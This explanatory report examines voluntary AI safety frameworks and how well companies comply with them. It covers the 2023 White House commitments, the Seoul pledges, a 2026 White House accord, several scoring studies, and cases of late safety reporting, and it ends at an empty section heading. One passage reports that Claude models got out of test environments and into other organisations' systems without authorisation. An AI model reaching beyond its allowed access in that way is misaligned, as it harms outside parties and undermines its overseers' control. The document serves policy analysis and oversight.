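# Compliance with voluntary AI safety frameworks, and the enforcement features that make them bind

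## Voluntary AI safety frameworks and what it means for one to bind

A voluntary AI safety framework is a set of safety commitments that an AI company adopts without being legally required to. Companies write some of these frameworks alone and agree on others with governments. Most of the commitments concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and they vary little between frameworks. Companies promise to test their models for dangerous capabilities, guard them against theft and misuse, and report what they find. Breaking these promises usually has no legal consequence. A commitment is binding when breaking it brings a consequence that the company cannot waive on its own, such as a fine or the loss of a government contract.

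Governments have relied on voluntary frameworks largely because AI develops faster than they can write rules for it. Sanger (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that this was the reasoning in Washington in 2023, and it was much the same three years later.

### The frameworks of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 President Joe Biden announced safety commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including Nvidia, joined in September. The companies promised to have staff and outside experts attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect model weights (the numerical parameters that let whoever holds them run the model), and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. They meant the commitments to last until regulation covered the same matters.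 No outside body was responsible for checking compliance.

Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that the Biden White House knew at the time that pledges would not be enough, so it followed them with an executive order. The order set up an AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department to write standards and test models before release. President Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office, and the institute, now renamed, has since played only a small role.

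Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable, and the steps the company would take to stay below them. The strongest clause committed a company not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds, but each company set those thresholds itself.

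Developers had already published documents of the kind that the Seoul summit called for, known as frontier AI frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the summit. A frontier AI framework is a set of conditional promises. The company names the dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, describes the evidence that would show a model has them, and lists the safeguards that each level of capability requires before work continues. These promises are more exact than anything in the 2023 commitments, but they do not bind in the sense above, because the company can rewrite them shortly before they would constrain it.

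### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

By 2026 the US government had moved further towards self-regulation. In June Trump signed an executive order that let federal agencies vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agreed (Newsday, 2026). On 29 September, he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

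Infosecurity Magazine lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. (Later White House statements list SpaceX instead of xAI.) All six companies had signed at least one of the earlier pledges. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed an earlier pledge in 2023.

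The text fills one page, plus a page of signatures. Its core is a set of four layers, which National Law Review describes in most detail:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The text singles out cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the possibility that a model hacks into technical systems or gains access to them in ways nobody intended.
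2. An internal checking team. Its staff establish whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems that they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls from outside the company.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. The committee receives the reports of the internal team and the outside auditor, and sees to it that the company deals with what they have found.

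Incidents during AI testing directly prompted the passage on hacking. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

Whether the page binds depends more on what it omits. National Law Review points out that it creates no legal requirement or penalty and puts no federal agency in charge of supervision. The signatories did not settle who counts as an independent auditor or what an auditor must test, and they did not promise to publish the audits. They also did not specify what a board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem to it. As a result, Tom Wheeler writes, the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler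 (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

The pact's verbs are also weak. *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published in Homeland Security News Wire, is by a writer who negotiated agreements with companies for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign investments for security risks. It notes that the signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, wording that no company could violate. The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Infosecurity Magazine reads the pact more generously, as committing the signatories to the measures whether or not Congress later turns them into law. Sanger goes further, reporting a commitment to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle on what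 they saw. National Law Review's account of the four layers mentions no such power, so it is safer to assume that the text promises only an auditor.

On the day of the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short, according to *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026). Trump called the pact "morally binding", but the signed page contains no consequences for companies that fall short.

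The original text also had no deadlines, but some have since been added. On 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed dates with them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House on the terms. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity are due the same day. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and by then the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance. The News International reports the meeting as an obligation, but the White House's wording does not commit the companies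 to holding it.

These dates make compliance easier to check. From January 2027, an outsider can ask whether a company such as Meta has hired an auditor and expect a yes or no answer. The dates do not change the penalty for noncompliance, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor on the meeting, still describes the accord as "nonbinding".

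The task force is the closest thing the accord has to a supervisor. Trump announced it on 4 October, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) names its four leaders, including Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson. Its main job is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day deadline, so the report should arrive around the middle of February 2027. The task force can convene the companies and ask for dates, but none of the accounts of the accord describes a power to punish a company that misses one.

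### Features that can make a framework bind

CFIUS's agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable, and enforceable, a standard that shows what the 2026 accord lacks. Lawmakers have separate tools for giving an agreement as a whole these properties. The table lists eight and where the accord stands on each.

| Feature | How it works | White House accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
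| Precise wording | The text fixes who must do what, and by when, so that an outsider can tell a breach from a kept promise | "Should" for the four layers; some dates since December 2026 |
| Reporting | The company must disclose test results or incidents to an agency or the public | No duty to publish audit results |
| Agency review | Officials examine the company's practices; a review that they start without a complaint is a compliance review | No agency in charge |
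| Private lawsuits | A private right of action lets affected people sue over a violation themselves | None |
| Outside audit | A body outside the company checks its conduct against stated criteria, whoever pays | Yes, but with no criteria stated |
| Penalties | A regulator or court imposes a fine or another sanction | None |
| Loss of funds or contracts | The government stops paying or buying from a company in breach | None |
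| Whistleblower protection | The law forbids retaliation against staff who report a breach, and sometimes rewards them | Not among the four layers |

Some states have passed AI safety laws that use several of these tools, and the European Union has its own. A voluntary promise can also become enforceable under a law that doesn't mention it. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and it has treated a company's broken privacy promise as a deception of its customers. Under Ferguson it has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies, and the task force is considering how existing liability law might apply to them, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). If a company ignored a safety commitment it had published, the FTC could in principle bring a deception case. It is unclear whether the FTC would do so over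 an AI framework, and a vague promise would be a weak basis for one.

Law can also discourage compliance. The signatories made only one unqualified promise, to meet and set standards together, and keeping it could expose a company to a legal risk that breaking it would not. Crowell & Moring warn that this cooperation may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI developers over alleged coordination to "pace" development.

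### The expected-penalty model

The usual way to reason about penalties goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who used it to analyze crime in 1968. A firm that cares only about profit compares its gain from a violation, *g*, with the expected penalty, which is the probability *p* of being caught and punished multiplied by the fine, *F*. The firm obeys when *p* × *F* is greater than *g*, or equivalently, when *F* is greater than *g* / *p*.

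Suppose a company can release a model early and earn an extra $50 million by skipping a round of safety tests, and the authorities punish one such violation in five. A $200 million fine would not deter the company, because the expected penalty is $40 million and the company would still come out $10 million ahead on average. The fine would have to exceed $250 million. If the authorities punished half of all violations, a fine above $100 million would be enough. But if the law capped the fine at $10 million, no amount of enforcement would deter the company, because even certain punishment would cost it less than it gained.

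A violation leads to a fine only if someone notices it, someone acts on it, and the case succeeds. If the chances of these steps are 50 per cent, 50 per cent and 80 per cent, they multiply to the one in five used in the example. Most of the features in the table raise one of these chances. Reporting duties, audits and whistleblowers make a violation more likely to be noticed. Agency review and private lawsuits make it more likely that someone acts, lawsuits because a case no longer depends on an official's willingness to bring it. Precise wording makes the case more likely to succeed. If the rule is so vague that only 20 per cent of cases succeed, the overall probability falls to one in twenty, and the fine needed to deter the same $50 million violation rises to $1 billion.

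Under the accord *F* is zero, so the model predicts that companies will keep the promises that suit them anyway and drop the rest whenever keeping them costs money. That prediction may well be too pessimistic, because the model leaves out at least three things.

Reputation is one thing that can make a voluntary framework bind. If customers, investors or its own researchers catch a company breaking a promise, it can lose business and staff without any court being involved. But this only works when outsiders learn of the breach, and the signatories of the accord have not promised to publish their audits.

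The model also leaves out organisational routines. Much of what a large company does follows procedures set up years ago, and few employees weigh gains against fines before each decision. A safety team with a budget and a role in the release process tends to keep working after the pressure that created it has gone. But a company can also break a rule through carelessness, without expecting to gain from it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta described the incidents they disclosed as things that went wrong in testing. A larger fine would affect such accidents only indirectly, by giving managers a reason to spend more on prevention.

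A sense of duty can also bind managers. Some people keep a promise because they gave it, and calling a commitment "morally binding" appeals to that. This sense of duty is hard to observe from outside and may not survive a change of chief executive.

### Three questions about any promise

Arguments about whether voluntary frameworks "work" often run together three questions that need different evidence.

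- Did the company do what it promised?
- Did the promise change what the company did?
- Did the change reduce harm?

If ten companies pledge to set up an internal safety team and eight have one a year later, the compliance rate, meaning the share that meets a stated requirement under a stated method of checking, is 80 per cent. But if seven of those eight already had a team when they signed, the pledge can account for at most one new team, and the eighth company may have been planning its team anyway. The real situation is similar, since Crowell & Moring observe that many AI developers had internal safety teams before the accord called for them. Measuring a pledge's effect requires comparing the companies that made it with the same companies beforehand or with similar companies that never made it. Microsoft and Amazon are not a clean comparison group for the accord because they had signed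 earlier pledges.

The third question is harder still. The one new team might catch a dangerous fault before release, or it might spend its year writing policies that nobody reads. Paper compliance means producing the required document, signature or policy without the conduct it describes. It fully satisfies the first question but does nothing for the third. Conversely, a company may miss a deadline because its staff were busy with a more urgent danger.

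Even the answer to the first question depends on who gives it. Under the December dates, a committee of the company's own board carries out the first formal review of whether the company has complied with the accord. This is a self-assessment, an organisation's own judgement of whether it meets a requirement, however independent the committee's members are of the management.

### Why compare AI safety with antidiscrimination law

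The accord is too new to have a record, and the older AI frameworks go back only to 2023. US federal antidiscrimination law dates from the 1960s and resembles AI safety in several ways. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers to discriminate but did not spell out what counted as discrimination, so agencies, courts and companies had to work out what compliance meant, much as they would with a duty to keep "robust" controls. Employers knew far more about their own hiring than officials did, and AI developers have the same advantage over any regulator. The government also used several enforcement tools on the same conduct at the same time. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) handled workers' complaints, workers could sue for themselves, and the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) in the Labor Department reviewed the practices of federal contractors, who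 could lose their contracts. Researchers can therefore compare the tools, which nobody can yet do for AI.

The differences are large. Antidiscrimination law covers many employers that hire, promote and pay people every year, so researchers can measure whether outcomes change after a rule or a review. The accord has only six signatories. The harms that worry people most, such as an AI-enabled biological attack, are rare or have never happened, and a year without one is weak evidence that the safeguards work. Lesser incidents can be counted, but the companies disclose most of them, so a rising number may mean worse safety or more candid reporting. A rejected job applicant also knows about the rejection and can sue, while the future victims of an AI accident do not know who they are. The comparison is therefore a better guide to how a tool works, such as whether outside reviewers find what a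 company's own reports omit, than to how much it would affect AI companies.

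## Studies that score AI companies against their commitments

No official body was checking whether companies kept the 2023 White House commitments, so academics and non-profit groups began to do so. Most of them turn a text into a list of questions, look for answers in documents that the companies publish, and add up the points. In an early exercise by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 15 researchers scored company policies against 42 practices recommended in a UK government document, and no company met more than 82 per cent of them. Later studies scored companies against their own promises.

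### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments, 15 in 2023 and Apple in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on a verbatim excerpt from the text, which gave 480 scores. They accepted as evidence only material the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, safety frameworks and model cards (documents that describe a model's abilities, limits and test results).

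Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 questions and agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent. The whole team then settled the rest. Wang and colleagues call this level of agreement substantial, but two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree on about half. Disagreement on about a quarter of the questions suggests that the commitments were often hard to interpret, and the researchers name ambiguous wording as a main cause.

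The companies earned 256 of the 480 points, an average of 53.3 per cent. (Abstracts of different versions of the paper give the average as 52, 53 or 54 per cent.) OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points, or 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with four points, or 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores varied just as widely between commitments.

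| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark AI-generated audio and images, or record their origin | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' capabilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research the risks of AI to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share safety information with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
| Help to meet society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
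| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Secure model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two average scores for weight security, which ranks last on either figure, because it scores Palantir inconsistently. The abstract gives 17 per cent, and the text counts Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero. The full score table gives Palantir all three points, which raises the average to 23 per cent and leaves ten companies at zero.

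The score for watermarking is high partly because companies whose models don't generate audio or images received the points by default. Anthropic got all four of its points this way. The eight companies whose models do generate them still averaged 84 per cent, higher than the average for any other commitment. Most of the eight help run an industry coalition that sets standards for labelling content, so they had their own reasons to do this work.

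The six highest-scoring companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models. They averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten. The scorers gave Amazon and Anthropic two information-sharing points each for belonging to the Forum, but two points out of 30 account for only a small part of the gap.

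Early signatories also scored higher. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 per cent. This is almost the same pattern as for Forum members, because the July group consisted of the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 37 per cent, below the September average, so signing early does not seem to have raised scores much by itself. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better.

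### How a sentence becomes a score

The scorers had to use judgement on the weight security commitment. The commitment is to keep model weights in "an appropriately secure environment", run a "robust insider threat detection program" that matches the protection of a company's most valuable trade secrets, and limit access to staff whose jobs require it. Wang and colleagues made each of these an indicator. The table gives their decisions for two companies.

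| Indicator | Amazon | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Secure environment | 1: it describes how it protects weights on its cloud service | 1: it lists controls meant specifically to protect weights |
| Insider threat programme | 0: no evidence specific to its flagship model, Nova | 1: its Responsible Scaling Policy indicates that a programme exists |
| Limited access | 0: no relevant evidence | 0: its policy discusses tools for managing access, but does not specifically mention weights |
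| Score | 33% | 67% |

The scorers chose to give the three parts equal weight, which the commitment does not do. They also had to decide how much evidence to require. The commitment requires a "robust" insider threat programme, but they gave Anthropic the point because its policy showed that it had a programme at all. An outsider could hardly establish more than that from a policy document.

Near misses were harder to score. A more lenient scorer might have assumed that a company with tools for managing access uses them on its most valuable files. Anthropic would then have scored 100 per cent on this commitment and 25 points in total, level with OpenAI. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic therefore depends on how the scorer reads one passage.

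Other commitments left even more room for judgement. One asks companies to "empower" their trust and safety teams and to protect children, without saying how. To judge whether teams were empowered, the researchers looked for a named team with adequate resources or the authority to act on risks, and only Google and Inflection passed. The researchers credited any constructive step, even where a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta therefore got the point on protecting children for working with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child sexual exploitation. The researchers came to doubt whether commitments this vague mean anything.

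### What a zero means

A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without disclosing it and still scored badly.

A score of zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise for some commitments than for others. If a company promised to report the results of adversarial testing and no report exists, it has broken that promise. A scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws has to be public to work, so the eight companies with zero on that commitment probably had no such scheme for their AI systems. Weight security has the lowest average score, but its scores are also the least informative, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. Wang and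 colleagues respond that each of the three weight security indicators had been met publicly by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

The scores can also be too generous, because a point usually rests on the company's own description of its conduct. The researchers did reject some claims. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but they gave credit only for sharing beyond public disclosure. Unlike researchers in fields with regular inspections, however, they could not check whether the practices companies described were really in place.

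A study of this design also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, because a company that sells a model wants customers to know what it can do. The automated part of their search also covered the whole of 2023, so it could pick up steps that companies had taken months before they signed. A score of 53 per cent estimates how much of the promised conduct was publicly visible at the end of 2024, and the commitments could have caused anywhere from almost none to nearly all of that conduct.

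Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments:

1. Precise wording. Each commitment should name a specific goal and say what evidence would show that a company has met it.
2. Clear targeting. Duties should fit a company's role. Guarding model weights makes little sense for a signatory that mostly does not develop models.
3. Public verification. Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did for each commitment.

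In 2024, a later set of White House commitments, on AI-generated sexual images, followed some of this advice by giving Meta and Microsoft different duties. The 2026 accord instead applies the same four layers to Nvidia, whose main business is chips, as to companies whose main business is models.

### The AI Safety Index

The newest broad scoring exercise is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition scores nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Institute staff collected company documents, press reports and safety benchmark results, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five returned.

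Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each grading the domains they knew best, on the US school scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3). They could decide how to weigh the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+ (2.66). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoided an F in existential safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, and none of them got higher than a D+.

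These grades measure companies against the reviewers' own standard of good practice, not against the companies' commitments, so a company that kept a set of weak promises perfectly could still fail. Some indicators cover matters on which a company may have promised nothing, such as military use of its models. Others cover whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's survey.

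The index is still useful for tracking how promises have changed. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development as their models neared danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. A compliance score can miss such a retreat. If researchers check a company's conduct against the current text of its commitments, deleting a promise may even raise its score.

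The reviewers also looked at what companies had done, especially in the risk assessment domain. They found that no company had tested the flagship models they examined in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures whether a model makes people better at causing harm. They also found almost no independent review of companies' safety tests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had paid some of their outside testers.

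*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) presented the previous edition, which covered eight companies, in December 2025. Since then, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Comparing the two editions requires some care, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. xAI also did not return the survey, for the first time since the first edition. Part of its fall may therefore come from the new indicators and the missing survey response, although it received poor grades in every domain.

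The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say about themselves, so it has to assume that their official reports are true.

### Who has published a framework

The main Seoul promise is much easier to check, because each company agreed to publish a document by a fixed date. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the companies that signed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks which companies have published. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven frameworks, and xAI's was still a draft.

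METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that four more companies joined the original sixteen signatories, and twelve of the twenty, or 60 per cent, have since published a framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, name six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. They do not list IBM and Samsung, which also signed at Seoul, among the companies with a framework or those without one. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

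The 60 per cent figure is the most objective in any of these studies, because whether a document exists leaves little room for disagreement. It is also the easiest for a company to improve without changing what it does. A tracker counts a framework whether it contains many pages of specific tests or little more than general principles. It also counts a framework that lets the company relax its safeguards if competitors have weaker ones, an exception that one of the index's reviewers found across the developers.

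### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, scored the twelve published frameworks on what they commit each company to. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. On each criterion, a framework scores between 0 per cent, if it does not mention the matter, and 100 per cent, if it is exemplary. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" it.

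No framework came close to full marks. Anthropic's scored 34 per cent, OpenAI's 33 and Cohere's, the lowest, 8, with a median of 18. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, taken from industries with decades of practice, so the low scores are not very surprising. Their comparison of each company with its peers is more informative. A framework that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51 per cent, nearly three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the combined framework would score 75 per cent against a median of 20. Companies that leave out a risk officer or an internal audit cannot easily argue that such provisions are impossible to write, because a competitor's framework already includes them.

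If the trackers required a measurable risk threshold, they would find far fewer than twelve companies in compliance, and the rate would fall well below 60 per cent. The Seoul promise included risk thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve frameworks scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would accept, often because they relied on words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. METR lists Cohere as having kept its promise, although SaferAI's researchers rated its framework at 8 per cent.

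The ratings have limits. Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value, so their ratings do not show whether a company follows its framework or whether its thresholds are sensible. A company could score well for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which then came third with 24 per cent. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so that readers can check for favouritism. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

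### Where the rankings agree

The studies measure different things. METR records whether a framework exists, and Stelling and colleagues rate its contents. Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring whether companies do what they promised, but only for conduct that leaves public evidence. The AI Safety Index combines all three kinds of measure with the reviewers' views on what companies should do. The table compares results for ten companies, and a dash means the study did not cover the company.

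| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Overall safety grade (Future of Life Institute) | Safety framework grade (Future of Life Institute) | Framework content (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B- | 34% |
| Google | 77% | C | C | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | – | – | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | – | – | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C- | 21% |
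| Nvidia | 50% | – | – | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | – | – | 8% |
| xAI | – | F | D | 16% |
| Mistral | – | F | F | No framework |

OpenAI and Anthropic are the top two in every column, though their order changes and the gaps between them are mostly small. Eight companies appear in both the first and last columns, and their order is similar in the two studies. The rank correlation is about 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Companies that fulfilled more of their White House commitments also tend to have more detailed frameworks.

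The scorecards differ most on Google and Meta. Google scores higher than Meta in every column except the last, where Meta leads by one percentage point. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes concrete scenarios in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, while Google's relies more on discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent because it also counted factors such as published safety research. Both results can be right, since Meta may have written slightly firmer commitments but done less safety work.

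The studies drew on many of the same public documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Future of Life Institute also took its indicators for safety frameworks and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, although its own reviewers set the grades. A company whose large policy staff documents everything would rank high in all of these studies, even if its models were no safer.

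Whether companies follow their frameworks remains the least studied question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes outside assessments of compliance as limited, partly because most frameworks are new and companies publish little about how they apply them. There is also no standard outside audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that when assessors see non-public information, the developer can influence what they examine, when they examine it and what they publish. For now, outsiders can most easily spot a breach when a company has promised to publish something, as when xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results.

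## Cases in which companies kept, missed or rewrote their commitments

Readers can see from a score how much of a promise a company visibly kept, but not why. Individual cases shed more light on the reasons because they include dates, statements and sometimes a change of course. When a company makes a sacrifice in the name of safety, it usually credits its framework, while sceptics suspect it of responding to bad publicity or protecting its business. The framework is the better explanation if it called for that exact step in advance and the company acted before outsiders complained.

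### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it had promised three times to publish safety information about its models, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) recount in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. In the White House commitments of July 2023, it agreed to report on the safety evaluations, significant limitations and adversarial testing results of every major public release more powerful than the state of the art. It made similar promises in a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and at Seoul in May 2024. In the Seoul text published by the UK Government, companies also commit to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments help assess a model's risks.

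Google said the new model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but it published no safety report at launch. The dates in the table come from Nolan and Kahn, TIME, and *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model as "experimental" and soon opens it to all free users |
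| 2 April | Google tells Fortune that it tested the model before release and that a model card is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Gemini's head of product tells TechCrunch that the card is missing because the release is experimental |
| 9 April | Fortune reports that there is still no card |
| 16 April | Google publishes a card with a brief section on safety tests |
| 28 April | Google adds details of specific evaluations and mentions outside testers without naming them |
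| 29 August | 60 UK parliamentarians accuse Google of breaking its Seoul commitments |

Google rejected the criticism. In April it called any suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate", according to Fortune, and in August it said that it was fulfilling its public commitments. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promises one detailed technical report per family of models, after the series becomes generally available. The detailed report appeared in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

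Whether Google broke its commitments depends partly on two omissions in the wording. The passages on public reporting set no deadline, so a report published 22 days after the model was late only if we make the natural assumption that people need safety information as soon as they can use a model. The Seoul text also does not define "deploy". Google treated the March release as a trial before the real launch, although hundreds of millions of people could use the model. The parliamentarians replied that the label "experimental" did not remove Google's obligations, and asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public has access.

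The case against Google is stronger on outside testing. In April the company did not answer when Fortune asked directly whether British or American government testers had examined the model. It told TIME only in August that, after the release, it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. The Seoul commitments require companies to explain what part governments play, so PauseAI reasonably counts Google's silence as a breach. The commitments do not require a government test before release, since they ask companies to consider outside results only "as appropriate".

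Press coverage may have affected the timing of the model card less than it seems. Google published the card a week after Fortune's article, but it had promised the card a week before the article, and the card covered the "preview" version that followed the experimental one. The August disclosure looks more like a response to pressure, because Google answered a question it had left unanswered for months only when 60 parliamentarians signed a complaint.

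Google faced no penalty, but it reported faster afterwards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out in November, the same month as the model. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a wider partnership with the UK institute and named three outside organisations that test its models, including Gemini 3. The parliamentarians had asked for prompt reports and named testers. However, California and the European Union were by then starting to require developers to publish how they manage severe risks, so the letter may explain only part of the change.

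OpenAI was also late with a safety report. It released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's, although it said it had tested the tool rigorously before release. It then announced that it would publish no safety report for GPT-4.1, because the model was "not a frontier model". The Seoul text partly supports this argument, since it covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and OpenAI's own o3 beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But each company decides for itself whether its model is advanced enough to need a report.

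### xAI's late framework

When the Seoul deadline passed in February 2025, xAI had only a draft of its framework ready, and it set itself a new deadline of 10 May for the final version. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that this date had passed as well, and Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported it within days. (Both articles say that the draft appeared at the Seoul summit, which had taken place nine months earlier.)

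xAI's finished Risk Management Framework (2025) is dated 20 August 2025, 102 days after the second deadline and more than six months after the first. In July, with the framework still overdue, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) notes that xAI had not publicly agreed to the White House commitments, so critics could hold it only to its Seoul promises.

The August text covers malicious use and loss of control, and outlines thresholds, metrics and procedures that xAI "may utilize". Because these are only possible steps, readers learn little about what xAI would do when a model crossed a threshold.

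The final text came more than three months after the watchdog's complaint, so neither the promise nor the publicity seems to have hurried the company much. Legal requirements are a more likely explanation for the later versions. On 31 December 2025 xAI issued a revised version, renamed the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish such a framework, took effect the next day. The June 2026 version from xAI (2026) takes some terms from the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act.

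### Anthropic's stronger safeguards of May 2025

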